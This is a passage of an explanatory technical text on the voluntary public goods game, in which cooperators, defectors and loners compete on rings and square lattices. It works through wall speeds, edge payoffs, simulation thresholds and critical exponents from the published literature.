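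Winkler, Reichenbach and Frey (2010) point out in *Coexistence in a One-Dimensional Cyclic Dominance Process* that when strategies advance at different rates, the two walls bounding a domain move apart or together at the difference between their speeds. This difference is the domain's net growth rate.

The strategy that wins on the three-domain ring may lose on a ring with many domains. *Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Models with Inhomogeneous Reaction Rates* (2010) reports one-dimensional simulations in which the survivor was the "weakest" species, the one that displaces its victim most slowly. With B = 4, c = 1 and σ = 2, that would be the cooperators, although they are the first to vanish from the three-domain ring. This is plausibly because, with many domains, a few groups of cooperators can survive until the defectors are gone. Only loners are then left around them, and cooperators displace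 loners.

But the weakest species doesn't always win. *Mobility and asymmetry effects in one-dimensional rock-paper-scissors games* (Venkat and Pleimling, 2010) lets neighbours of different species swap places as well as displace each other. In one set of simulations of 5,000 individuals, A displaced B slightly faster than B displaced C or C displaced A. A survived most often when A and B rarely swapped places, B when they swapped somewhat more often, and C when they swapped most often. Players in the standard loner model don't swap places, but these results show that the ranking of displacement rates alone doesn't determine the winner.

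The rule that the first strategy to vanish decides the winner is more reliable, because once only two strategies remain, their arrangement no longer affects which one wins. *Performance of weak species in the simplest generalization of the rock-paper-scissors model* (2020) reports a similar pattern in lattice simulations with four species. After one species died out, two others generally did too, and the survivor was the prey of the first to disappear.

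### When rare mutations restart the process

Winkler and colleagues distinguish mutants that can displace their neighbours, such as a loner among defectors, from mutants that their neighbours can displace. The first kind creates two walls that move apart, and the second usually disappears quickly. If all walls advance one site per unit of time and mutants of the first kind appear at a low rate μ per site, the ring has about √(2μ) walls per site. For example, one such mutation per 20,000 players per unit of time produces about one wall per 100 players. At that rate, a ring much longer than 100 players keeps all three strategies, while a much shorter one usually has only one at a time.

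Like Traulsen and Hauert, Jeong and colleagues assume that mutants appear one at a time. For this to hold, mutations must be rarer on a ring than in a well-mixed population, because takeovers are slower. The formulas in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak, 2017) show that if payoffs make no difference, a single mutant that eventually takes over needs an average of 166,650 updates on a ring of 100 players, compared with 9,900 in a well-mixed population of the same size.

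The long-run averages depend on the strength of selection multiplied by the number of players. If this product is far below 1, most takeovers happen by chance, and small differences in wall speed determine which strategy is slightly more common. Jeong and colleagues rank the strategies as Antal and colleagues did, by adding up each one's advantages over the others. For large rings, these sums are the net growth rates from the three-domain ring. Cooperators therefore outnumber defectors under birth-death updating if R − σ − 2c > 2c − σ, which simplifies to c < B/5. The loner's income doesn't affect this condition because it lowers both sides equally. Under death-birth updating, the condition is c < 7B/11.

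If the product is far above 1, mutants take over only when their walls advance on average, so the population cycles from cooperators to defectors to loners and back. A mutant's chance of taking over is then proportional to its wall speed, and the time spent in each state is inversely proportional to the speed at which the next strategy advances. Under birth-death updating, this gives

$$C:D:L=\frac{1}{2c}:\frac{1}{\sigma}:\frac{1}{R-\sigma}.$$

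Cooperators outnumber defectors if σ is above 2c. With B = 4, c = 1 and σ = 2, the population spends half its time as all loners, a quarter as all cooperators and a quarter as all defectors. If σ is 0.5 instead, it spends 69% of its time as all defectors. Under death-birth updating, cooperators outnumber defectors if σ is above (4/3)(c − B/2). This threshold is negative when B is above 2c, so any positive σ is enough.

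Whether cooperators or defectors are more common depends on the strength of selection, w. For 10,000 players under birth-death updating, with B = 1, c = 0.25 and σ = 0.6, Jeong and colleagues find that cooperators outnumber defectors only when w is between about 0.0003 and 0.25. At very high w, each mutant's chance of taking over is almost the same as in a well-mixed population under strong selection. The population therefore again spends about half its time as all loners, with defectors very slightly more common than cooperators.

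Chance matters more under death-birth updating, even at very high w, because the player who dies is chosen before payoffs have any effect. Altrock and colleagues' formulas show that in any update, a single loner among defectors is twice as likely to replace a neighbor as to die. It therefore takes over with probability two thirds.

### More than one type of loner

Jeong and colleagues also allow n types of loner, all with the same income σ. This is equivalent to having one type and making mutations towards it n times as likely as mutations away from it. When selection is weak enough for chance to dominate, cooperators outnumber defectors in a large population under these conditions:

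| Types of loner | Birth-death ring or well-mixed population | Death-birth ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | c < B/2 |
| 1 | c < B/5 | c < 7B/11 |
| 2 | c < B/3 | c < 5B/7 |
| 4 | c < B/2 | c < 4B/5 |

With more types of loner, a population of defectors is more likely to give way to loners, and then to cooperators. As the number of types, n, increases without limit, cooperators outnumber defectors whenever R is above P, and Jeong and colleagues describe the dilemma as completely resolved. But cooperators can outnumber defectors and still be rare, because with weak selection loners are present for about n/(n + 2) of the time, or two thirds with four types.

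On large rings where selection outweighs chance, additional types mainly reduce the time the population spends as all defectors. The birth-death condition becomes nσ > 2c, and the ratio of loners to cooperators doesn't change.

### Do space and opting out reinforce each other?

Jeong and colleagues find little evidence that the ring and loners reinforce each other. With weak selection, a death-birth ring without loners favours cooperators over defectors if c is below B/2, and a well-mixed population with loners does so if c is below B/5. Combining the ring and loners raises the limit to 7B/11, or about 0.64B, which is less than the 0.7B obtained by adding the two separate limits. The researchers attribute this to the two mechanisms working separately. Space lets cooperators cluster, and opting out lets loners invade defectors.

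Comparing the combined limit with the sum of the two separate limits is a demanding test, however, because c cannot exceed B. With four types of loner, each mechanism alone gives a limit of B/2, so the combination would pass only if cooperation succeeded at any cost below B. The actual combined limit is 4B/5, which is still well above B/2.

Jeong and colleagues also argue that the mechanisms can counteract each other under very strong selection. Cooperators then outnumber defectors in a well-mixed population if c is below σ, but on a death-birth ring only if c is below B/2. Some payoffs satisfy only the first condition, but c is then above B/2, so R = B − c is below B/2 and therefore below σ. Staying out would then yield a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, a case the voluntary game excludes. Within the usual range of payoffs, therefore, a death-birth ring never loses cooperation that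 very strong selection would favour in a well-mixed population. A large ring with birth-death updating can lose it, because very strong selection there makes defectors more common than cooperators even when c is below σ.

### From one row to three

On a ring, one strategy tends to take over because collisions between walls remove domains and, without mutation, nothing creates new ones. *Three is much more than two in coarsening dynamics of cyclic competitions* (Mitarai, Gunnarson and colleagues, 2015) tested how many stacked rings it takes to change this, letting each of three equally matched species occasionally invade the neighbouring ring. Two stacked rings became more alike and their domains kept merging, as on a single ring. With three rings, new domains could form as fast as old ones disappeared, and all three species persisted.

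The third row matters because it can preserve a species that the other two have lost at the same position. When that species invades again, it creates new walls. When all sites updated simultaneously, frequent invasion between rows made the rows identical, and the domains began merging again. When sites updated one at a time, random differences between the rows kept reappearing, and the species continued to coexist at every invasion rate that Mitarai and colleagues could test on large enough systems.

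## Cluster edges and junctions on a lattice

Every wall on a ring has the same shape, but walls on a square lattice can bend, turn corners and develop bumps, and domains of all three strategies can meet at a junction. These shapes affect what players earn. Loners never push back a wide domain of cooperators on a ring, but on a lattice they can displace cooperators at the edge of a domain if those cooperators also touch defectors.

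### What players earn along a wall

The calculations below apply Szabó and Hauert's payoff formula to single sites on the four-neighbour lattice, with r = 2.2 and σ = 1. They don't report these payoffs in their paper. As in their simulations, each player's payoff comes only from the group of five centred on that player.

The shape of the boundary between cooperators and loners hardly affects their payoffs. A cooperator with at least one cooperating neighbour and no defecting ones earns r − 1 = 1.2, however many of its other neighbours are loners, while a loner earns 1. The cooperator therefore earns 0.2 more than the loner across a straight boundary, at a corner and even at the tip of a bump one player wide. Only a solitary cooperator among loners has no advantage.

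Shape hardly matters between loners and defectors either. A defector whose neighbours are all defectors or loners earns 0, while a loner earns 1. The exception is a defector with only loners as neighbours, which also earns 1.

Where cooperators border defectors, the shape of the boundary determines who earns more. With no loners nearby, each cooperator in a player's group adds r/5 = 0.44 to that player's payoff, and contributing costs 1. A cooperator therefore earns more than a neighbouring defector only if its group contains at least three more cooperators, counting itself, than the defector's group. Three is also the largest possible difference, because each player belongs to the other's group. It occurs only when the cooperator's other three neighbours all cooperate and the defector's other three all defect, as on a straight boundary.

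| Place | Cooperator's group | Cooperator earns | Neighbouring defector's group | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight wall | 4 C, 1 D | 0.76 | 1 C, 4 D | 0.44 |
| Corner of a cooperator domain | 3 C, 2 D | 0.32 | 1 C, 4 D | 0.44 |
| Cooperator one site ahead of a straight wall | 2 C, 3 D | −0.12 | 2 C, 3 D (beside it) | 0.88 |
| Side of a line of defectors one player wide | 4 C, 1 D | 0.76 | 2 C, 3 D | 0.88 |
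| Tip of such a line | 4 C, 1 D | 0.76 | 3 C, 2 D | 1.32 |
| Lone defector inside a cooperator domain | 4 C, 1 D | 0.76 | 4 C, 1 D | 1.76 |

Cooperators lead only in the first row. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, derive matching conditions for the same payoffs without loners. In groups of five, cooperators can advance along straight edges if r is above 5/3 and at corners if r is above 5/2. Defectors can still invade in some places until r reaches 5, where a cooperator's payoff equals that of the defector at the tip of a line of defectors.

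### How defectors get past a straight wall

A straight wall soon becomes uneven when players update one at a time. Suppose a defector on the wall copies the cooperator opposite, which it does in 90% of comparisons at Szabó and Hauert's values of K and τ. The new cooperator now stands one site ahead of the others, with defectors on three sides, and earns −0.12. The defectors on either side of it now touch two cooperators each instead of one, so their payoff doubles from 0.44 to 0.88. They now earn more than the cooperators opposite them, who earn 0.76 and were ahead before the change.

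The new cooperator usually returns to defection within a generation or two. In roughly one case in four, however, the irregularity created by the cooperators' advance first lets a defector replace a cooperator in the original row beside the new cooperator. This defector touches three cooperators and earns 1.32, so its neighbours are likely to copy it.

Simulations in *Coevolutionary success-driven multigames* (2014) show the same reversal on a lattice without loners. The lattice started with stripes of cooperators and defectors, each 20 players wide. At first, while the boundaries between stripes were straight, cooperators gained ground under every setting. Under some settings, defectors then won it back and eventually eliminated the cooperators.

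Cluster edges stay straight more easily when all players update at once, because a whole row of cooperators can advance together. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, updating one player at a time makes the edges irregular and favours defectors, so cooperators in the two-player game with eight neighbours withstand a higher temptation to defect when all players update at once. Szabó and Hauert similarly describe clusters of cooperators on the four-neighbour lattice expanding along straight edges, while defectors invade at corners and along irregular edges.

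### How loners displace cooperators

A cooperator earns rf − 1, where f is the share of cooperators among the participants in its group. This is less than the loner's income if f is below (1 + σ)/r, which is 0.91 in the example. A single defector in a group of five lowers f to 0.8, so every cooperator who touches a defector earns less than a loner would. This has no effect on a straight wall between cooperators and defectors, because the cooperators there have no loner to copy, but at a junction they may have one.

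Consider a cooperator with two cooperators, one defector and one loner as neighbours. Three of the four participants in its group cooperate, so it earns

$$\frac{3r}{4}-1 = 0.65,$$

and the loner earns 1. In general, the loner earns more if

$$\frac{3r}{4}-1<\sigma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r<\frac{4(1+\sigma)}{3}.$$

For σ = 1, the limit is about 2.67. Other combinations of neighbours are worse for the cooperator.

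| Cooperator's neighbours | Participants in its group | Cooperator earns | A loner earns more if | Limit for σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 C, 1 D, 1 L | 3 C, 1 D | 0.65 | r < 4(1 + σ)/3 | 2.67 |
| 1 C, 1 D, 2 L | 2 C, 1 D | 0.47 | r < 3(1 + σ)/2 | 3 |
| 1 C, 2 D, 1 L | 2 C, 2 D | 0.10 | r < 2(1 + σ) | 4 |
| 1 D, 3 L | 1 C, 1 D | 0.10 | r < 2(1 + σ) | 4 |

So if r is below 4(1 + σ)/3, loners earn more than any cooperator who touches both a loner and a defector. At Szabó and Hauert's noise level, the cooperator in the first row becomes a loner with probability 0.92 when it compares itself with its loner neighbour, whereas the probability would be 0.05 without the defector.

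The process can continue along an edge, for example when a cooperator domain has defectors above it and loners to its right. Once the corner cooperator becomes a loner, the next cooperator along the top edge has a defector above, a loner to the right and two cooperators as its other neighbours. It also earns 0.65 and is likely to become a loner, which exposes the cooperator after it.

Cooperators one row further down don't touch the defectors, so they still earn 1.2 and can win back the lost sites. But a cooperator on a regained site touches a defector again and earns less than a loner. Meanwhile, the loners in the edge row displace the defectors above them, who no longer have cooperators to exploit. The loners replace the exposed cooperators and form a layer between the remaining cooperators and the defectors.

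A thick cluster can survive this process because it has cooperators behind the edge. A strip of cooperators one player wide, with defectors on one side and loners on the other, has none. Its members earn 0.65, or possibly less at the ends, so loners can remove the whole strip.

Loners beat only some of the defectors at a junction. A defector earns rf, which is more than the loner's σ if cooperators make up over 45% of the participants in its group. A defector with two cooperators, another defector and a loner as neighbours earns 1.1, slightly more than the loner. With one cooperator, two defectors and a loner, it earns 0.55. Loners therefore mainly displace defectors who have few cooperators left to exploit, while defectors at the tip of an invasion can resist them.

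Loners can displace cooperators when r < 4(1 + σ)/3, but this condition isn't enough for a takeover. With σ = 1, Szabó and Hauert found all three strategies coexisting at r = 2.035, well below the limit of 2.67. Cooperators who don't touch defectors continue to displace loners, so the outcome depends on how many such cooperators there are.

If each site is equally likely to hold any of the three strategies at the start of a simulation, 80% of cooperators have at least one defecting neighbour, and 62% have both a defector and a loner as neighbours. To earn 1.2, a cooperator needs at least one cooperating neighbour and no defecting ones, and only 19% meet both conditions.

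In one version of Hauert's simulations, with r = 2.2, every player copied the player with the highest payoff in the neighbourhood. Cooperators tended to die out within the first few generations because the lattice was rather small. It could take several attempts to see all three strategies coexist, or a larger lattice, where some clusters are more likely to survive. If the cooperators die out, loners displace the remaining defectors.

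### Travelling waves and shielding

When enough clusters survive, the three kinds of wall can produce travelling waves. The simplest example starts with a strip of defectors next to a strip of loners in a world of cooperators, an initial state that Szabó and Hauert suggest for simulations with few defectors. If the loners are to the left of the defectors, the defectors advance right into the cooperators, the loners follow into the sites the defectors held, and cooperators from the left move into the loners' territory. All three walls move in the same direction, as on the ring with three domains.

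The leading wall moves this way only because it becomes irregular. While it is perfectly straight, cooperators earn more than defectors there, and the wall would tend to move left. The loners' advance behind the defectors and the cooperators' advance behind the loners don't depend on irregularities.

Hauert reports travelling waves at r = 2.2, both when players always copied the neighbour with the highest payoff and when 80% of players updated at a time, copying neighbours with higher payoffs with a probability proportional to the difference. In another simulation, with eight neighbours per player and random groups of five, clusters of cooperators expanded into loner territory at r = 2.5 while defectors invaded the clusters from the other side. These results agree with the order of the walls in the calculation, although the neighbourhoods and update rules differ.

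*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes simulations of the plain rock-paper-scissors game that started from parallel stripes or concentric rings. The wave fronts became more and more irregular until the lattice was a patchwork of domains. In the voluntary two-player game, too, each site cycles through the strategies repeatedly, but different parts of the lattice are at different stages. Szabó and Hauert found that this keeps the overall shares of the strategies fairly steady even though the domains keep moving.

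Loners in these patterns also protect cooperators. When a loner replaces the defector opposite a cooperator on a straight wall, the cooperator's payoff rises from 0.76 to 1.2, and it no longer has a defector to copy. This protection is temporary because the cooperators later displace the loners and may meet defectors again on the far side. By then, the loners may have eliminated many of the defectors.

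The arrangement in the published snapshots depends on r. At r = 2.035, Szabó and Hauert observed small islands of defectors invading the territory of cooperators, and loners invading the defectors in turn. The payoff of cooperators is then only 0.035 higher than that of loners. A loner that compares itself with a cooperator across the wall switches with probability 0.34, and a cooperator that compares itself with a loner switches with probability 0.21. At r = 2.2, these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.05. Cooperators therefore advance on loners much more slowly at r = 2.035, which helps explain why the domains of both were large.

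Few defectors remain under these conditions, but Hauert notes that they keep the domains moving. Without them, cooperators would displace the loners, who need defectors to open up new territory.

At r = 3.8, Hauert describes a nested arrangement in which defectors surround clusters of cooperators and loners surround the defectors. Occasionally, cooperators break through the ring of defectors and spread among the loners. Without loners, random imitation would have driven these cooperators extinct. The payoff formula suggests why a breakout can succeed at this value of r. Outside the ring, a cooperator whose neighbours are one cooperator, one defector and two loners earns 1.53 at r = 3.8, but only 0.47 at r = 2.2. Loners earn σ = 1, so such a cooperator can hold its site against them only at r = 3.8.

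Cluster size also matters. Canova and Arenzon let players move to neighbouring empty sites in the two-player game. On sparsely occupied lattices, loners surrounded small, isolated groups of cooperators, and waves of defectors swept through these groups. Canova and Arenzon attribute the loners' success to the lack of large groups in which cooperators could support each other. This explanation fits the calculation for junctions, since most members of a small group are at its edge, where defectors can reach them directly.

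### A test with exiters

The two-player game with exiters is a simple test of this reasoning. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from defectors or exiters, while an exiter earns 4σ. Each member of a two-by-two block of cooperators has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, so exiters next to the block can displace its members if σ is above 0.5. A cooperator on a straight edge has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, which suggests a threshold of 0.75.

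At a junction, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours also earns 2, whether its other two neighbours are exiters, defectors or one of each. In a two-by-two block of cooperators surrounded by ordinary loners, each member earns 2 + 2σ, which is more than a loner's 4σ for any σ below 1. If a defector replaces one of a member's two loner neighbours, the member earns 2 + σ, and the remaining loner earns more only if σ is above 2/3. Exiters can separate cooperators from defectors just as loners do, but they are much more dangerous to the cooperators next to them.

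In the simulations of Shen and colleagues, exiters took over when σ was above about 0.52, so the estimate from the small block is far better than the one from the straight edge. Neither estimate depends on the temptation b, and the simulated threshold was about the same for b = 1.02 and b = 1.4.

A step in the boundary helps explain why straight edges don't protect cooperators. If a wide domain of cooperators has an unfinished row on top, the cooperator at the end of that row has one cooperating neighbour beside it and one below, so it earns 2. The exiter just beyond the end of the row touches that cooperator and also the cooperator below it, which is on a straight edge and earns 3.

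If noise is negligible and σ is between 0.5 and 0.75, the cooperator at the end of the row copies an exiter whenever it picks one of its two exiter neighbours, which happens half the time. The exiter just beyond the row becomes a cooperator only if it picks the player below, which happens a quarter of the time, so the row tends to shrink. If σ is below 0.5, the cooperator at the end never copies an exiter, while the exiter copies either of its cooperating neighbours if it picks one, so the row grows.

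Noise moves the balance slightly. Let p be the probability that the cooperator at the end becomes an exiter when it compares itself with one. The row retreats at a rate of p/2 and advances at a rate of about 1/4 + (1 − p)/4. These rates are equal if p = 2/3, which under the imitation rule requires

$$4\sigma-2=K\ln 2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma=\frac12+\frac{K\ln 2}{4}.$$

With K = 0.1, as in the simulations, the balance is at σ ≈ 0.517. Shen and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it probably matches their result more closely than such a simplified calculation justifies, because it covers only one kind of site and leaves out defectors.

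Their snapshots for b = 1.9 show both sides of the threshold. At a moderately high exit payoff, exiters eliminated the defectors, but small pockets of cooperators survived and later displaced the exiters. At a higher exit payoff, cooperators came under pressure from both defectors and exiters and died out first. The defectors died out soon after, leaving only exiters. The outcome depended on whether small pockets of cooperators could survive, so the payoff in a small block is a useful guide.

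### Why such estimates are only approximate

Comparing payoffs at one site shows which player has the advantage there, but not how often that arrangement occurs. In the game without loners, cooperators have the advantage on a straight wall if r is above 5/3, but in Szabó and Hauert's simulations they survived only if r was above about 4.5. Flores and colleagues explain that advances along edges happen much less often than invasions by defectors. Pair approximation tracks the frequencies of neighbouring pairs and estimates larger patterns from them. It still puts the threshold at only 2.7, because the patterns that matter involve more than two players at a time.

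Noise can also change the outcome without changing who earns more at any site. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, cooperators in the two-player game without loners can survive at b = 1.03 if the noise level K is between about 0.08 and 1.15. They die out if the noise is above or below this range. A calculation that assumes players always copy whoever earns more would not show this.

The estimates for the group game also assume that each player collects a payoff only from the group centred on it. Flores and colleagues show how to add up the payoffs from all five of a player's groups. If their method is applied to a straight wall between cooperators and defectors, cooperators have the advantage only when r is above 25/11 (about 2.27), instead of 5/3. At r = 2.2, defectors would then have the advantage even on a straight wall. Yet across whole lattices, Flores and colleagues generally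 found more cooperation when players collected payoffs from all five groups than from one.

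## When loners win, persist or vanish on a lattice

Predicting the outcome for a whole lattice requires simulations. Szabó and Hauert simulated the voluntary public goods game on square lattices with 400 to 2,000 sites a side and four neighbours per player, using σ = 1 and K = τ = 0.1. They usually started from a random mix of strategies, let each strategy's share settle, then averaged it over time.

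If r is below 1 + σ = 2, loners take over because staying out gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. Between 2 and 4.6005, all three strategies coexist. Above 4.6005, loners die out, leaving a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Without loners, cooperators survive only if r is above 4.526, and at lower values defectors almost always take over. Adding loners lets cooperators survive at any r above 2. As r falls from 4.6 towards 2, loners become more common and defectors rarer, while the cooperators' share changes much less.

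The game's usual condition, σ < r − 1, rules out the loner takeover below r = 2. When this condition holds, loners take over this lattice only if the cooperators die out by chance.

### Other neighbourhoods and group sizes

The table compares these thresholds with results for other neighbourhoods. The first row is from Szabó and Hauert, and the second is from simulations by Hauert in which each player has eight neighbours and plays in random groups of five. The remaining rows are from the 2003 paper by Hauert and Szabó, who also used honeycomb lattices, where each player has six neighbours. The last column gives thresholds for the same games without loners, and its value in the second row comes from Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*.

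| Neighbours | Group size | σ | Only loners below r = | No loners above r = | No defectors above r = | Without loners, cooperators survive above r = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4.6005 | – | 4.526 |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3.01 | 3.68 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.15 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.8 | 2.03 | 3.7 | 4.725 | 3.265 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.87 | 1.9375 | 1.735 |
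| 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.675 |

Loners die out at 4.6 in the first row and at 2.7 in the third, although both rows use four neighbours and groups of five. The different values of σ can't be the main reason, because the thresholds without loners are just as far apart. The imitation rules are a more likely cause. In the 2003 simulations, players never copy a neighbour who earns less, and they compare average payoffs from several games instead of the payoff from one.

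Without loners, larger groups make cooperation much harder to sustain. The threshold for cooperators rises from 2.4 in groups of five to 3.265 in groups of nine. With loners, it rises only from 1.8 to 2.03. For groups of seven, the thresholds imply that loners extend the range for cooperators by 0.95. Hauert and Szabó list this advantage as 1.35, but that is the width of the range where all three strategies coexist.

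The last row has no coexistence. When players on a honeycomb lattice interact in pairs, cooperators can eliminate defectors without help once r reaches 1.8. Cooperators also begin to earn more than loners at this value, so the outcome changes directly from all loners to all cooperators.

Groups of nine are the only case in the table where loners take over even though mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than staying out, which happens when r is between 1.8 and 2.03. Hauert and Szabó don't explain this, but cooperators with eight neighbours are more exposed to defectors than those with four. The simulations started with 20% defectors, so about 41% of cooperators with four neighbours initially had no defector next to them, compared with 17% of those with eight. If the cooperators die out early, loners displace the defectors. The lattices were only 200 to 300 sites wide, and cooperators might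 survive at lower values of r on larger ones.

Coexistence doesn't necessarily make players better off than staying out. In groups larger than two, Hauert and Szabó found that the average payoff stayed very close to the loner's payoff σ whenever all three strategies coexisted, much as it does in the cycles of a well-mixed population. In pairs on the square lattice it fell below σ, so players would have earned more if they had all stayed out. Mutual cooperation paid at most 0.87 in that range of r, barely more than the loner's 0.8. In the two-player game with σ = 0.3, where mutual cooperation pays 1, Szabó and Hauert found average payoffs above σ.

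### Why loners depend on defectors

Loners gain sites from defectors and lose them to cooperators, so they die out if defectors become too rare. In Szabó and Hauert's two-player game, this happens when the temptation b is below 1.0262, because cooperators can then resist defectors well enough to keep them rare.

This dependence also explains why loners in the table never die out at a value of r where cooperators still need them. When loners are nearly extinct and r is too low for cooperators to survive without them, defectors eliminate the cooperators. The last few loners are then surrounded by defectors, which they can easily displace, so loners recover unless they die out by chance first.

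The two thresholds can be very close, as in the first two rows. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, found a similar pattern in the two-player game with σ = 0.3 and a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation. Loners died out when the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its net benefit, c/(B − c), was below 0.016. Without loners, cooperators survived up to a ratio of 0.021. Between these values, loners persisted even though cooperators could have survived without them.

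When the temptation to defect, b, is above 1.0262, loners become more common and defectors rarer as b rises. This is surprising because b affects only what defectors earn. According to Hauert and Szabó, helping one strategy in a cycle benefits the strategy that displaces it.

A simple model from *Evolutionary games on graphs* shows how this works. Applied to the present game, it has defectors displace cooperators at rate α, loners displace defectors at rate β and cooperators displace loners at rate γ. If x, y and z are the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners in a well-mixed population, then

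$$\dot x=x(\gamma z-\alpha y),\qquad \dot y=y(\alpha x-\beta z),\qquad \dot z=z(\beta y-\gamma x).$$

All three shares stay constant when

$$x:y:z=\beta:\gamma:\alpha .$$

The loners' share is therefore proportional to α, the rate at which defectors displace cooperators. If all three rates are equal, each strategy has a third of the population. If only α then doubles, loners rise to one half, and cooperators and defectors fall to a quarter each. This happens because faster displacement leaves fewer cooperators, the only players that displace loners, so loners spread by replacing defectors.

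At a cost ratio of 0.4, Hauert and Szabó measured 27% cooperators, 23% defectors and 50% loners on the lattice. These shares are close to those the equations give when α is twice as large as β and γ, even though the lattice game has no fixed rates.

Physicists call the reverse effect "survival of the weakest". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game* that weakening one strategy mainly harms the strategy that displaces it. They replace loners with a version of tit-for-tat, whose players give nothing to defectors but help cooperators and one another to different degrees. Like loners, these players displace defectors and lose to cooperators.

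On a 600 by 600 lattice, the tit-for-tat players could take over when they gave one another very little. Cooperators first replaced most of them, and defectors then eliminated the cooperators. A few isolated clusters of tit-for-tat players survived among the defectors and slowly displaced them. Wang and colleagues found no such takeover in a well-mixed population. Their model has no loners, but it shows that a strategy in the loner's position can win after almost disappearing.

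### How loners die out

The loners' extinction near r = 4.6 resembles directed percolation, a standard model in physics that describes processes like water seeping down through porous rock. Water in one pore may reach several pores below it or none. If enough passages are open, some of the water continues indefinitely; otherwise it eventually stops.

The same model describes how an infection spreads if time takes the place of depth in the rock. Each infected person may infect others before recovering, and the disease can't return once nobody has it. Loners on a lattice behave similarly. A small group of loners may grow, split, merge with another group or disappear. Without mutation, no new loners can appear after the last one is gone.

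Szabó and Hauert found that close to the threshold, the share of loners is proportional to

$$(4.6005-r)^{0.58}.$$

If r moves ten times closer to the threshold of 4.6005, the share of loners falls by a factor of about 3.8, compared with 10 for a linear decline. Loners therefore remain fairly common until r is very close to the threshold, and then their share drops steeply.

Physicists care more about the exponent than the threshold because small changes to the imitation rule usually move the threshold but leave the exponent the same. Models that share such exponents belong to one "universality class". The review *Universality classes in nonequilibrium lattice systems* gives 0.584 for directed percolation in two dimensions, well within the uncertainty of 0.03 in Szabó and Hauert's result. For cooperators in the game without loners, they measured 0.55 ± 0.03, a range that just excludes the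 directed percolation value. They still place the cooperators' extinction in the directed percolation class, because isolated groups of cooperators move, merge and split as that model describes.

It is less obvious that loners should belong to this class, because they disappear from a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors. When cooperators die out in the compulsory game, they leave a uniform population of defectors. A group of loners may do well or badly depending on how many defectors are nearby. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains that these differences average out over large distances and long times, so the exponent stays the same.

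The review *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* compares the standing of directed percolation among models with irreversible extinction to that of the Ising model of magnetism in equilibrium physics. Physical examples took a long time to find. *How to experimentally probe universal features of absorbing phase transitions* (2017) reports that the first convincing one in two dimensions came in 2007, from experiments with turbulent liquid crystals.

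### What happens just above r = 2

The change at the lower threshold is quite different. As r falls towards 2, the share of defectors shrinks in proportion to r − 2, and the shares of cooperators and loners both approach one half. Once r drops below 2, the loners' share jumps from about half to the whole population, and cooperators disappear.

The equations for cyclic dominance help explain why defectors become rare. In those equations, the defectors' share is proportional to γ, the rate at which cooperators displace loners. When r is close to 2, cooperators earn only slightly more than loners, so γ is close to zero. The equations explain why cooperators and loners become equally common only if loners displace defectors as fast as defectors displace cooperators.

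Domains of cooperators and loners grow as r approaches 2. Szabó and Hauert measured their size as the distance over which two sites still tend to have the same strategy. This distance is proportional to 1/(r − 2), so it doubles each time r moves halfway to 2.

This pattern resembles the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down. Neighbouring magnets tend to point the same way, but heat disturbs them. At high temperatures, the grid contains small patches of each direction. As the temperature falls towards a critical point, the patches grow and the balance between up and down fluctuates more strongly. In the lattice game, cooperators and loners correspond to the two directions, and approaching r = 2 corresponds to cooling the magnet towards its critical point.

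Szabó and Hauert found that χ, the variance of the cooperators' or loners' share multiplied by the number of sites, grows as $(r-2)^{-1.72}$. This exponent is close to the two-dimensional Ising model's 7/4, or 1.75. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes χ about 3.3 times as large in both models.

Szabó and Hauert warn against taking the comparison too literally. The noise K plays a similar role to temperature, and r acts somewhat like a magnetic field that favours cooperators. But the outcome depends on the loner's income, which has no direct counterpart in the magnet. The lattice game also requires a third strategy to keep the other two in balance. According to EvoLudo, a website of interactive game simulations, a vanishing fraction of defectors is enough to maintain equal shares of cooperators and loners.

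### When chance eliminates a strategy

These few defectors can easily die out by chance. If they do, cooperators take over the lattice, because they earn more than loners and no defectors are left to exploit them. A small simulation just above r = 2 may end with only cooperators, even though all three strategies would coexist on a larger lattice. Just below r = 2, the same simulation would end with only loners.

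Szabó and Hauert's measurements show how large the lattice must be. The quantity χ for defectors stays roughly constant near the threshold. On a lattice M sites wide, the typical fluctuation in their share is √χ/M, while their average share is proportional to r − 2. Defectors are safe only if their average share is much larger than the fluctuation, which requires

$$M\gg\frac{\text{constant}}{r-2}.$$

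Halving the distance to the threshold therefore requires a lattice twice as wide, with four times as many players, to keep the same margin of safety.

The starting state also matters, because a random mix may lose a strategy before the usual pattern of domains has formed. Szabó and Hauert suggest starting at a higher value of r, where defectors are common, and lowering it gradually. Another remedy is to start with strips of defectors and loners among cooperators, as described earlier. In their 2003 simulations, Hauert and Szabó started with fewer defectors than cooperators or loners. For the compulsory game, they started with 80% cooperators to reduce the chance that cooperators would die out early.

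If cooperators die out, loners displace the defectors and take over. If loners die out, defectors take over unless cooperators can survive without loners. On Szabó and Hauert's lattice, defectors take over if r is below 4.526, and the two strategies coexist if r is between 4.526 and 4.6005. According to EvoLudo, cooperators that coexist with defectors without loners are substantially rarer than they would be with even a tiny fraction of loners present.

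### How the imitation rule and empty sites affect takeover

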